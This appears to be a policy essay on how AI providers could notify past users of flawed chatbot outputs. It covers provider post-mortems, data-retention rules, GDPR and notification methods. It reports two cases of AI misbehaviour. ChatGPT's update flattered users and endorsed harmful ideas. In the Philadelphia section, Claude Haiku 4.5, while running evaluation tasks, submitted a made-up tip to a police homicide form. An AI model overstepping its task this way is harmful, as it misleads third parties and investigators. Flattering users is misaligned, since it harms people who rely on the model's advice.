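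OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good before the release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, which it later described as "the wrong call". It then monitored early usage and feedback, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users were therefore exposed for about five days at most, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

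OpenAI told the public through two posts on its website. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called the first "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, published on 2 May. He likened it to a good post-mortem, an engineering team's written account of what failed and why. Neither post mentions an email, a message inside ChatGPT or any other contact with individual users. OpenAI may still have contacted them, but people would almost certainly have noticed a mailing to hundreds of millions of users.

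OpenAI's advice to users was about future conversations. In its first post, it told them they could give ChatGPT custom instructions and promised them a choice of default personalities. It did not suggest that anyone reconsider what ChatGPT had told them the previous weekend.

Suppose a man asked ChatGPT that Saturday whether to leave his job without another one lined up, and it praised his courage. He could work out from the dates in the second post that he had used the flawed version, but only if he came across the post and remembered when he had asked. A banner on his old conversation could have warned him that answers from those days were often too agreeable, and advised him to get a second opinion on any decision he had based on them.

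Half a billion warnings would mostly have gone to people who didn't need them, since most conversations that weekend were probably about recipes, homework and spreadsheets, where flattery does little damage. But OpenAI could have added the same advice to its two posts without sending anyone a message. It clearly understood the danger by the second post, which said that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, written after a New York Times article about people who spiralled after talking to a chatbot, describes the updated model as endorsing harmful ideas. People who are spiralling seem unlikely to read a company's posts about how it trains its models.

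OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated badly. It hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes (the list of changes in each version) contained too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations. Microsoft already gives product teams a similar design guideline, to tell users when an AI system changes. OpenAI's promise is useful, but a company writes release notes before it knows about a flaw. The man would have learned from perfect notes on 25 April that ChatGPT's personality was changing, but not that the change was a mistake.

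### Claude's three faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave worse answers than usual for several weeks in the summer of 2025 because of three separate faults in the systems that run it. The dates and shares in the table come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Models affected | Exposure window | Published reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September that took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own services | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
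| Stray characters and errors in the text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for the Opus models, 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet 4 | "A small subset of users" |
| The model sometimes lost its most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, apparently Opus 3, and possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | No figure |

The first fault became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server during the episode. Some were affected much more than others, because a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

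The second fault could insert a Thai greeting into an English answer, or an obvious error into code. The third came from a bug in the software that translates Anthropic's code for its chips. Because of this bug, the same question could get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next.

Users began complaining in early August that Claude had gotten worse, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

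Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read people's conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company said this "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". The limits probably prolonged users' exposure to the faults, though Anthropic doesn't estimate by how much. It said it would build better tools for investigating complaints without giving up the privacy protections.

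The same controls need not have stopped Anthropic from warning users. Anthropic calculated that 30% of Claude Code users were affected, so it must have been able to link misdirected messages to user accounts, or at least to a sample of them. It could then probably have listed the affected accounts without reading any conversations. The list would have included too many people, since many will have had only one slightly worse answer, but the company could have started with users whose conversations got stuck on the wrong server.

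Anthropic instead used its status page, where it reports outages, and then the post-mortem. It updated the status page entries, *Model output quality* (2025), as its engineers learned more. On 9 September it gave dates for two faults and mentioned Opus 4.1 only as a model it was still watching. It added Opus 3 on 12 September. On 17 September it marked the incident as resolved and linked to the post-mortem, which gave the dates for Opus 4.1. A developer who had used Opus 4.1 in late August and read only the first notice would have had no dates to check for that model.

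Companies that used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms had a further problem, because the status page listed Anthropic's own services as affected but not those platforms. The first fault affected both, though rarely, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform, Bedrock. On the day Anthropic declared the incident over on its status page, it noted in the post-mortem that the fix was still being rolled out to Bedrock. At such low rates this may have harmed nobody, but it shows how easily a notice can fail to reach a deployer's customers.

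Anthropic gave no advice about past answers. It asked users to keep reporting problems, and a footnote told developers that in rare cases they might want to adjust a setting. A programmer would spot a Thai greeting immediately, but code that ran properly and handled an unusual case badly could be in a product today. With the published dates, a careful software team could at least review what Claude wrote for it between 29 August and 4 September, when the first fault was at its worst. A sentence recommending this would have made the post-mortem much more useful to past users.

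Neither Anthropic's account nor OpenAI's mentions a refund or credit for the affected days.

### Wrong answers about voting in 2026

It is hard to give an exposure window for wrong answers about elections, because a correct answer can go out of date without any change to the model. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains that election rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models with 400 prompts each. The prompts covered ten states, chosen partly because their rules had recently changed or might soon change.

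A larger study by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, gives error rates for individual chatbots. Its researchers took common questions from Google's search suggestions and put them, word for word, to seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% of all the voting answers, fewer than half of those with errors, could mislead someone, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day.

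Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four, and ChatGPT to one in ten. People who asked in Spanish often got no usable answer. These figures come from test questions, so they don't show how many voters received a wrong answer or when the wrong answers began.

Gardner published the results on 26 October 2026, eight days before the midterm elections. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), Anthropic questioned part of the test, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. It is unclear from either company's reply whether it told users who had already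 received wrong answers.

It is reasonable to check Anthropic's objection, because a provider shouldn't warn people about a flaw in a product they weren't using. But checking takes time, and there were only eight days. Learning the right date on 4 November would not have helped a voter.

OpenAI had acted before that study came out. By 20 October, ChatGPT was showing American users links to official sources and voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local officials. OpenAI's announcement, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), includes no measures for people who had already received wrong answers. Anthropic also planned to use banners that draw on Democracy Works, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms*.

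The response to bad election answers was similar two years earlier. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test in which expert raters judged about half of the answers from several AI models inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States. Anthropic announced a pop-up for people who asked Claude about voting from then on.

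Voting is probably the easiest subject on which to warn past users. Advice to check a state's official election website is unlikely to harm anyone, unlike a vague drug warning. The advice is also the same whether a user got a right or wrong answer, so a provider doesn't have to work out which users were misinformed. In a study of nearly 1,000 chatbot answers from late 2025 and early 2026, States United Democracy Center (2026) found that chatbots directed voters to these sites less than half the time.

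A provider that already shows a banner about voting would need to add only one sentence, saying that some of its earlier answers were wrong and that anyone who asked before should check again. Its lawyers and press office might object to this more than its engineers would.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the page's form and sent it. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It added that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, and left the name and contact fields empty.

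The tip then stayed in the site's records for 81 days. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, two days before publishing a report on this and similar incidents, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they searched the tip records, found the submission and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never passed on.

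Of the responses described here, this one was the most like a laboratory correcting a result. Anthropic contacted the organisation that held the false information, which could then find the record and check whether anyone had acted on it. The police were an affected third party, since they hadn't asked Claude for anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company notified every government agency involved in the cases and briefed the White House, even though it judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

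Anthropic's situation was also unusually simple. The model had been working for Anthropic itself, so the company could presumably look up what the model had done without reading a customer's private conversation. There was one false tip, and the website showed whom to contact.

The notice was still very late. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the delay angered the police, and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, October 2026) reports that they called it "unacceptable". A delay of 81 days could matter a lot in a homicide investigation. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have spent part of the summer looking for a person Claude had made up, or questioned a real person who happened to match the tip.

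A legal deadline might not have helped much if, like Europe's 72-hour limit for reporting data breaches, it started only when the company became aware of the problem. Anthropic could have met such a deadline even with a delay of 81 days, if it had not noticed the tip for most of that time. A duty to warn needs to come with a duty to look for problems, like the daily checks that laboratories have to run.

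Anthropic didn't name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding names seems right when the affected party has already been told privately. The same reasons would be poor grounds for leaving out the name of a product or model version, because past users need it to tell whether they were affected.

### Whom each kind of notice reaches

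The developers' usual forms of notice were designed for purposes other than warning past users. Engineers write post-mortems for other engineers, and status pages exist mainly to show customers whether a service is down.

| Form of notice | Who is likely to see it | What a person with a past output can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Post-mortem | Engineers, journalists and keen users | The cause and the exposure window |
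| Release notes | People who follow product changes | What changed, but not a flaw found later |
| Status page | Businesses and developers who monitor the service | Dates and models, which may change as the company learns more |
| Credit or refund | Paying customers | That something went wrong, and perhaps when |
| Banner in the product | People who come back to it | Whatever the provider chooses to put there |
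| Individual message | People and organisations the provider can identify and contact | Which of their own outputs may be wrong, and what to do |

The first three depend on people going to look for news of a fault, which few car owners do even when a defect could kill them. Chatbot users have less reason to look, because a fluent answer gives no sign of a fault. The press also reads public posts and can spread the news much further. OpenAI's reversal got wide coverage, probably because the flattery was funny as well as alarming. A fault in how Anthropic directed its traffic was unlikely to get as much coverage, although it may have left behind more bad code.

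A post-mortem can also make it easier to tell people directly, because working out the exposure window is much of the work needed for an individual notice. Publishing the window also lets business customers search their own records, if they know which model version they were using.

A credit goes straight to a customer's account and could carry a short explanation, but it compensates people for poor service in proportion to what they paid. That might satisfy a company whose programmers had a slow week, but someone on the free version whom the chatbot had encouraged to stop eating would get nothing.

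OpenAI has emailed individual users when their data leaked, and Anthropic contacted the Philadelphia police about one false tip, so both companies can contact people directly. Their published accounts of how they handled flawed answers describe only public notices. The companies may have written privately to some business customers, but outsiders would seldom hear about it.

The difference is easier to defend for the GPT-4o update than for the worst-affected users of Claude Code. The update potentially affected nearly every ChatGPT user, and the harm depended on what each of them had asked, whereas Anthropic could probably have identified the worst-affected Claude Code users from its routing records. A banner attached to the old conversation would suit both cases because it needs no email address and no search through what people wrote, but it would not reach users who had deleted the conversation.

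## Reaching users whose conversations were not kept

Chatbot companies delete many conversations, often because users or business customers ask them to, and some services never store any. A banner on an old conversation can't reach users whose conversations were not kept. A provider may still be able to warn them through its list of accounts, a deployer's logs, a copy on the user's own device or a public announcement. Most of these methods depend on records or software that the provider set up before it found the flaw.

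### What providers store

How long a provider keeps a conversation depends mainly on the product and the user's settings. The table's retention periods for consumers come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The periods for businesses that call a model from their own software come from OpenAI's *Your data* and Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Some businesses can also get zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts or answers after replying.

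Encrypted services keep even less. WhatsApp users can talk to Meta's chatbot in a mode called Incognito Chat, and Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that "not even Meta" can read these conversations. Proton, best known for encrypted email, erases each exchange with its chatbot Lumo from its servers once Lumo has replied.

| How someone used the chatbot | What the provider keeps |
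|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, signed in | ChatGPT: until the user deletes it. Gemini: 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chat | ChatGPT and Claude: gone from the account at once and from the company's systems within 30 days |
| Temporary chat | ChatGPT: up to 30 days. Gemini: 72 hours |
| Chat without signing in | Gemini: no link to a Google account |
| Business interface, standard terms | OpenAI: logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic: up to 30 days for most models, at least 30 for the strongest |
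| Business interface, zero data retention | Nothing after the reply, with narrow exceptions |
| Encrypted service | Incognito Chat: nothing on Meta's servers. Lumo: no logs, and a chat history that Proton cannot read |
| Model on the user's own machine | Nothing, unless the user's software sends data back |

A flaw can take much longer than these periods to discover. In the invented case of the wrong maximum dose, the pharmacist wrote to the company after six weeks. If the company kept temporary chats for 30 days, it would already have deleted those from the first 12 days, and if it kept them for 72 hours, it would have only those from the last three days. The QRISK2 error in British patients' records went unnoticed for about seven years.

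Most exceptions to these limits concern misuse. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. Even under zero data retention, it keeps the results of its safety checks. An ordinary question about a medicine breaks no rule, so a conversation in which the AI answered one wrongly is kept only for the usual period.

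Providers also keep some copies of chats after removing the link to the user. Google keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them, but disconnects them from the user's account. With a user's permission, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for training for up to five years. A provider that found the wrong dose in such a copy could learn when the flaw began, but could not tell which user to warn.

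Files that a user saved separately also remain after the user deletes a ChatGPT conversation. If the care home manager had asked for a dosing sheet as a document and saved it to the account, OpenAI could still find it and attach a warning.

Data retention policies have become a selling point for business customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company requires at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's plan to serve its most advanced models without keeping customers' data. But Anthropic is also introducing an option for customers to hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, and it temporarily allows some customers zero retention. Both companies seem to be moving towards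 a system where only the customer has the conversations.

### Privacy law and Article 11

European privacy law discourages providers from keeping every conversation, even though doing so would make future warnings easier. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A related principle limits how long it may keep the data in a form that identifies people. Users can also ask the company to erase their data.

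Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that no longer needs to know who someone is doesn't have to keep or collect extra information to identify them "for the sole purpose of complying with this Regulation". If the company can show that it is unable to identify someone, that person loses some rights, such as access to their data, unless they supply details that let the company identify them. A chatbot provider that has unlinked its logs from user accounts can therefore decline to relink them when a user makes a GDPR request.

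The article removes an obligation under the GDPR, but it doesn't forbid a company to keep identifying records for a good reason or prevent another law from requiring them. Legislators could make AI providers keep certain records so that they can warn users later, much as laboratories must keep test reports.

A record-keeping requirement would still have to be proportionate. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications for at least six months. Those records covered who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. A law requiring providers to store every chatbot conversation would go further, and would probably be harder to defend than one requiring them to keep dates of use and model versions.

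### The order to keep deleted chats

An American court made OpenAI keep nearly all ChatGPT conversations for a few months in 2025. News organisations, including The New York Times, were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

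OpenAI did not commit to preserving the data without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed it to preserve and segregate all output data it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. On 26 June, the district judge, Sidney Stein, declined to overturn the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

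The order covered most consumer accounts and ordinary business use of the models. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no records of theirs to preserve.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving data from accounts linked to a list of website domains.

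The order shows that a large provider can suspend deletion at fairly short notice. A provider that received a credible complaint about a wrong dose could do the same on a much smaller scale, keeping only the conversations that name the medicine and deleting them once it had sent the warnings.

But preserved data helps a company warn users only if the company is allowed to use it for that purpose. OpenAI's store probably included deleted conversations from the weekend in April 2025 when ChatGPT flattered its users, because those were still within their 30-day retention period when the order arrived. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the store, and only to meet legal obligations, so it could not have used the store to warn people about the advice ChatGPT gave that weekend.

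Stored conversations can also end up in court. On 5 January 2026, Judge Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations from the tens of billions it routinely keeps, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs instead of producing the whole sample. The judges rejected that proposal, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A user could reasonably worry that a record kept for their safety would later go to lawyers in a lawsuit. This seems a stronger argument against storing every conversation than the cost of storage.

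### Seven ways to reach people

There are at least seven ways to find or reach past users, and providers have publicly used only a few of them in response to flawed AI outputs.

| Method | What must exist beforehand | Known use for flawed AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to every active account | Contact details and dates of use | None, though OpenAI has emailed users about data leaks |
| Search of stored conversations | The conversations, linked to accounts | None for users' chats. Anthropic traced its own model's actions and told the organisations affected |
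| Notice through deployers | Deployers' logs, with model versions | No published case of deployers searching their logs |
| Lookup that the user starts | A list of affected answers, and the user's copy | None |
| Error list checked on the device | A chat history on the device | None |
| Version stamp on each output | The stamp, and a list of flawed versions | Developer interfaces return a model name, but nobody publishes such a list |
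| Public announcement | A reliable exposure window | OpenAI and Anthropic |

"None" here means that no example is public. Providers may have written privately to customers.

### Writing to every active account

A provider can write to everyone who used the flawed version, whatever they asked. It works out when that version was in use, lists the accounts active then, narrows the list by country or language if the flaw allows, and sends everyone on it the same message. This method doesn't require the conversations, so it also reaches people who deleted theirs. Google, for example, keeps some data about how often someone uses Gemini until they close their Google account.

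The method might even work for an encrypted service. WhatsApp can see that someone has used Incognito Chat but not what they asked, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). A general notice reveals only that the recipient uses the chatbot.

It misses anyone who didn't sign in, anyone who has closed their account, and the care home residents. Its main disadvantage is that it bothers many people the flaw didn't affect. If 100,000 people were told the wrong dose and 150 million accounts were active in those six weeks, only one recipient in 1,500 would have had the wrong answer. The method is much better suited to a flaw that affected nearly everyone, like ChatGPT's flattery, than to an error about one medicine.

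### Searching stored conversations

A search produces a much shorter list. The provider first defines the error exactly, for example as any answer that gives the old maximum dose for this medicine. It then finds the stored conversations that name the medicine and checks each answer with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Staff then review a small sample of the matches, and the system looks up the accounts.

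Parts of this process already exist. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses Claude to study conversations without showing them to analysts. It extracts the topic of each conversation and leaves out identifying details. It then groups similar conversations, briefly describes each group and discards groups with too few users. Analysts see descriptions such as "questions about medicine doses", with a rough count.

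Clio could help a provider notice that many people were asking about a medicine, or estimate how many had received a certain kind of answer. It isn't meant to produce a list of users to contact, and its privacy protections make it bad at finding rare errors because they may remove small groups from the results. A notification system would also need software that matched the affected conversations to accounts and sent the messages, while showing staff only totals and a few samples without names.

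Even then, the provider would briefly hold a list of people who had asked about one medicine, and being on that list could reveal an illness. The GDPR gives health data extra protection. The provider should delete the list once it has sent the notices and followed up on any that failed.

### A worked example

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose users had 2 billion conversations with the chatbot during the six weeks, and one in 20,000 contained the wrong dose. That makes 100,000 conversations, each with a different person. The provider still has 70% of all conversations, including 70,000 of those with the wrong dose.

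It runs a classifier that finds 90% of the wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. The classifier finds 63,000 of the 70,000 wrong answers, but it also checks about 1.4 billion harmless conversations and raises about 1.4 million false alarms. Because the error is so rare, even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real cases, and only about 4% of the people on the list (63,000 out of 1.46 million) received the wrong dose.

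Now suppose the provider first selects the stored conversations that name the medicine. There are 2 million, including all 70,000 bad ones. The classifier still finds 63,000 of the bad ones, but it now checks only 1.93 million harmless conversations and raises about 1,900 false alarms, so about 97% of the conversations it flags are bad.

The 97% figure assumes that the classifier is as accurate on conversations about this medicine as on conversations in general, which may well be too generous. An answer that gives the right dose for a child, or quotes the wrong figure to correct it, is much harder to classify than a pancake recipe. If the false alarm rate among conversations about the medicine were 5%, there would be about 96,500 false alarms, and only 40% of the list would be correct. That might still be acceptable, because the extra recipients did ask about the medicine and would be told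 the right dose.

If 40% of the recipients read the notice, the losses add up like this:

| Stage | People who received the wrong dose |
|---|---|
| Got the answer | 100,000 |
| Provider still has the conversation | 70,000 |
| Classifier finds it | 63,000 |
| Person reads the notice | 25,200 |

About a quarter of those affected are warned. A perfect classifier would raise the number warned only to 28,000, and storing every conversation would raise it to 36,000. Doubling readership of the notice to 80% would raise it to 50,400. If a provider could do that with a clearer and better-delivered message, it would warn more people than by keeping everyone's deleted chats. People who read the notice must then act on it; the father, for example, still has to correct the card.

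The real result could easily be worse. People probably delete conversations about their health more often than conversations about recipes, and may choose temporary chats for health questions. In that case the provider would have fewer than 70% of the conversations it most needed.

### Asking deployers to search

When the wrong dose came through a pharmacy's app, the pharmacy may have the only record. The provider would send it the model version, the affected dates, a description of the error and, ideally, a ready-made search. The pharmacy would run the search on its logs, contact the customers it found and report the numbers. This works only if the pharmacy recorded which model version produced each answer, and many businesses may not think to do so.

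A business with zero data retention can still keep its own logs, because the setting only restricts what the provider stores. Some newer systems require customers to keep a record. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, looks for signs of misuse across related requests. Customers who combine it with zero data retention must set up storage that they control, where automated systems examine the content. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

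OpenAI built this to catch misuse, but it could also catch wrong answers. OpenAI would send out a check for the wrong dose, each customer would receive a list of its affected conversations, and OpenAI would get only a count. OpenAI could then follow up with customers that had many affected conversations but sent few notices. This seems the most promising approach for hospitals and banks that can't let a provider keep their data.

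Employers also deploy AI systems. According to Google, an administrator of its workplace products can choose to keep Gemini conversations indefinitely or have them deleted automatically after a period such as three months. For some of Anthropic's business customers, transcripts of certain sessions on employees' own computers stay available to the customer for six years by default.

Long records make a search easier, but they can expose employees' private information. A manager who searched staff conversations for the name of an HIV drug would learn who might be taking it. Having the software notify affected employees through their accounts and tell the manager only how many there were would be safer. Notices sent through deployers also don't reach the customers of any business that ignores the request to pass them on, and developers who downloaded a model may never receive that request.

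### Letting users look up an answer

With a lookup, users do the search themselves. The breach site Have I Been Pwned offers a well-tested lookup for leaked passwords. The user's computer turns the password into a hash, a 40-character code that is easy to calculate from the password but hard to reverse, and sends the site only the first five characters. The site returns every code in its list of leaked passwords that begins with those five, usually hundreds, and the computer looks for a match. The site's operators never learn which password the user was checking.

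An exact hash would work badly for chatbot answers, because replacing "4 tablets" with "four tablets" would produce a different hash. A reference number on each answer would be more practical. The user would enter the number to find out whether the answer was on the list, or the app would check automatically. But the provider can list an answer only if it knows the answer was wrong, and it can't check an answer it has erased.

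For erased answers, the provider could list subjects and dates, and the user would enter the name of the medicine and the week they asked. The password trick works poorly here because there are too few medicines. Five characters of such a code divide all possible entries into about a million groups. Each group contains many of the hundreds of millions of leaked passwords, but if there were only 5,000 names of medicines, nearly every name would have a group to itself, and sending five characters would amount to sending the name. Sending only the first character would be better, since it would leave about 300 possible medicines, but for a list this short it would be simpler to let everyone download all of it.

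A lookup has the same weakness as the American website for checking car recalls, since it helps only people who think to check.

### A list checked on the user's device

Software can do the checking without sending anyone's history to the provider. In 2020, Apple and Google built such a system to tell people they had been near someone with COVID-19, without the health authority needing a list of who had met whom. Phones broadcast random codes over Bluetooth, changed them every few minutes and stored the codes they received for about two weeks. Someone who tested positive could agree to publish the keys used to generate their codes. Every other phone regularly downloaded the published keys, compared them with the codes it had stored and showed a warning if the contact had been close and long enough.

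Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app for England and Wales had sent about 1.7 million notifications by the end of 2020. Using modelling, they estimated that it had prevented about 284,000 infections (range about 108,000 to 450,000). A separate comparison of areas with higher and lower app use gave about 594,000. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but many people evidently acted on a phone warning from a sender who didn't know who they were.

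For a chatbot, the provider would publish a list of known errors, each with the medicine, the wrong figure, the dates and the model version. The app would download the list every day and compare it with the conversations stored on the device. A small model on the phone could recognise different wordings of the same mistake. If the app found a match, it would show the user the old answer beside the correct one, without the provider learning of the match.

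This would suit services that leave the only record with the user. Lumo stores free and paid users' conversations on their own devices but erases guests' conversations when the session ends. A program that runs downloaded models could check the list each time it starts, much as antivirus software checks for updates. That may be the only practical way to warn individual users whose model runs entirely on their own machine.

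The method fails if the device has no history. Messages in Incognito Chat disappear by default and leave no record in the account, according to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations*. The app could keep a short note of the subject, date and model version, but people who choose a disappearing chat presumably don't want that note on their phone. A provider could make the note optional. Without it, the provider has to accept that these users have given up individual warnings about particular answers.

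### Stamps on copied answers

The care home's night staff have never used the chatbot, so their phones hold nothing to compare with a list, but they do have the dosing sheet. If the sheet were stamped with the provider, model version and time of the answer, anyone holding it could check whether that version was later found to be flawed.

Websites use a similar system. A site proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document with a serial number, issued by an organisation that browsers trust. If the organisation finds that it issued a certificate wrongly, or that someone has stolen the site's key, it adds the serial number to a public list of revoked certificates. The browser can then refuse the certificate, even though the site's copy still looks valid.

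A stamp would have to include more than the model's public name. DeepSeek kept one label through ten releases, and the faults Anthropic had in August 2025 were in its servers and software, so two people using the same model at the same moment could get answers of different quality. If the stamp gave the exact time and a reference number, the provider could work out which release, servers and software had produced the answer, provided it had kept a record of its own changes. That record would contain no personal data, so the provider could keep it for decades.

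The stamp survives only if people copy it along with the answer. It could stay in a file's hidden data or appear as a small code on a printed page, but someone who writes a number from the answer on a card will leave it off. Web certificates also show the risk of relying on people to check. For years, many browsers that couldn't reach the revocation service accepted the certificate anyway, because blocking the page annoyed users. Word processors and records systems would have to check stamps automatically, preferably against a downloaded list so that the provider didn't learn who was reading which document.

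### Announcing a flaw to everyone

A public announcement needs no user records, so it is the only way left to reach someone who used a chatbot without signing in and kept no digital copy of the conversation. Readers have to work out whether they are affected, as with substitute notice after a data breach. An announcement about the dose should therefore include the medicine's common brand names, the wrong figure, the correct one and the dates.

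The provider also has to put the announcement where the affected people are likely to see it. The father probably doesn't read an AI company's blog, but he buys the medicine. A poster at the pharmacy counter could reach him, and a note from the regulator to care homes could reach the night staff, without anyone knowing what they had asked. The chatbot could also tell anyone who asks about the medicine in the following months that earlier answers gave the wrong maximum dose. None of this requires new technology, but the provider would need help from pharmacists and regulators, and it would have little idea how many of the affected people it had reached.

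### Notices that reveal a secret

A warning can harm its recipient if someone else sees it. Families share accounts, and emails appear on locked phones. Suppose a man asked a chatbot about a drug for HIV and deleted the conversation so that his partner wouldn't find it. Three weeks later, the provider still has its copy and emails him a warning with the drug's name in the subject line. A woman who had asked how to leave a violent husband could be in danger if a similar message reached the family's shared inbox.

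A provider could reduce the risk by using a neutral subject line and showing the details only after the user signs in. Signing in offers little protection on a shared account, because everyone has the password. For deleted and temporary chats, it seems safer to send only the general notice that goes to every active account, unless the danger is severe. Users could also choose in advance where to receive safety notices. However, neutral wording probably gets less attention, which is why the monitor of the Takata recall wanted blunter letters.

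Criminals will imitate these notices. An email warning that "your AI assistant gave you dangerous medical advice", with a button to see the details, would be an effective way to steal passwords. It would also look much like the email a careful provider would send to protect the user's privacy. The provider can avoid this resemblance by leaving out links and asking people to open the app as they normally do, where they would find the same notice.

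A forged correction could do more damage than a stolen password, because someone who trusted it might replace the right dose on a medication card with a lethal one. Providers should therefore publish the text of every genuine notice at one permanent web address, so that a pharmacist, for example, can compare a customer's email with the original.

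## When an error is serious enough to warn about

Chatbots make mistakes every day, so a duty to warn about each one would never end. The invented chatbot held 2 billion conversations in six weeks. If 1% of them contained a factual error, that would have been about 480,000 conversations a day, and most of the errors would have been minor, such as the wrong release year for a film. A workable duty needs a way to separate ordinary errors from flaws, and then to identify the flaws that justify a warning.

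### Ordinary errors and flaws

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, adapted from how security researchers report software bugs to the companies responsible. The paper defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope of a model's design. Developers and users already expect some mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns very little from one spam email that gets through, and even thousands may fall within the filter's normal error rate. A systematic error, where the model fails across a whole category, is different from these expected mistakes.

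Under the proposal, a report about such errors must be statistically valid, and the vendor can reject one that relies on a biased sample. The vendor must publish what the system is for and, as precisely as possible, how well it should work. One example is a malware detector whose maker states that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and misses 10% of malicious ones.

Suppose a chatbot's provider expects 1% of its answers about maximum doses to be wrong. A pharmacist who gets one wrong answer in 20 tries hasn't shown much, because at that rate 20 tries would produce at least one wrong answer about 18% of the time. But if the provider then asks 1,000 times and gets 60 wrong answers instead of about 10, luck is not a plausible explanation.

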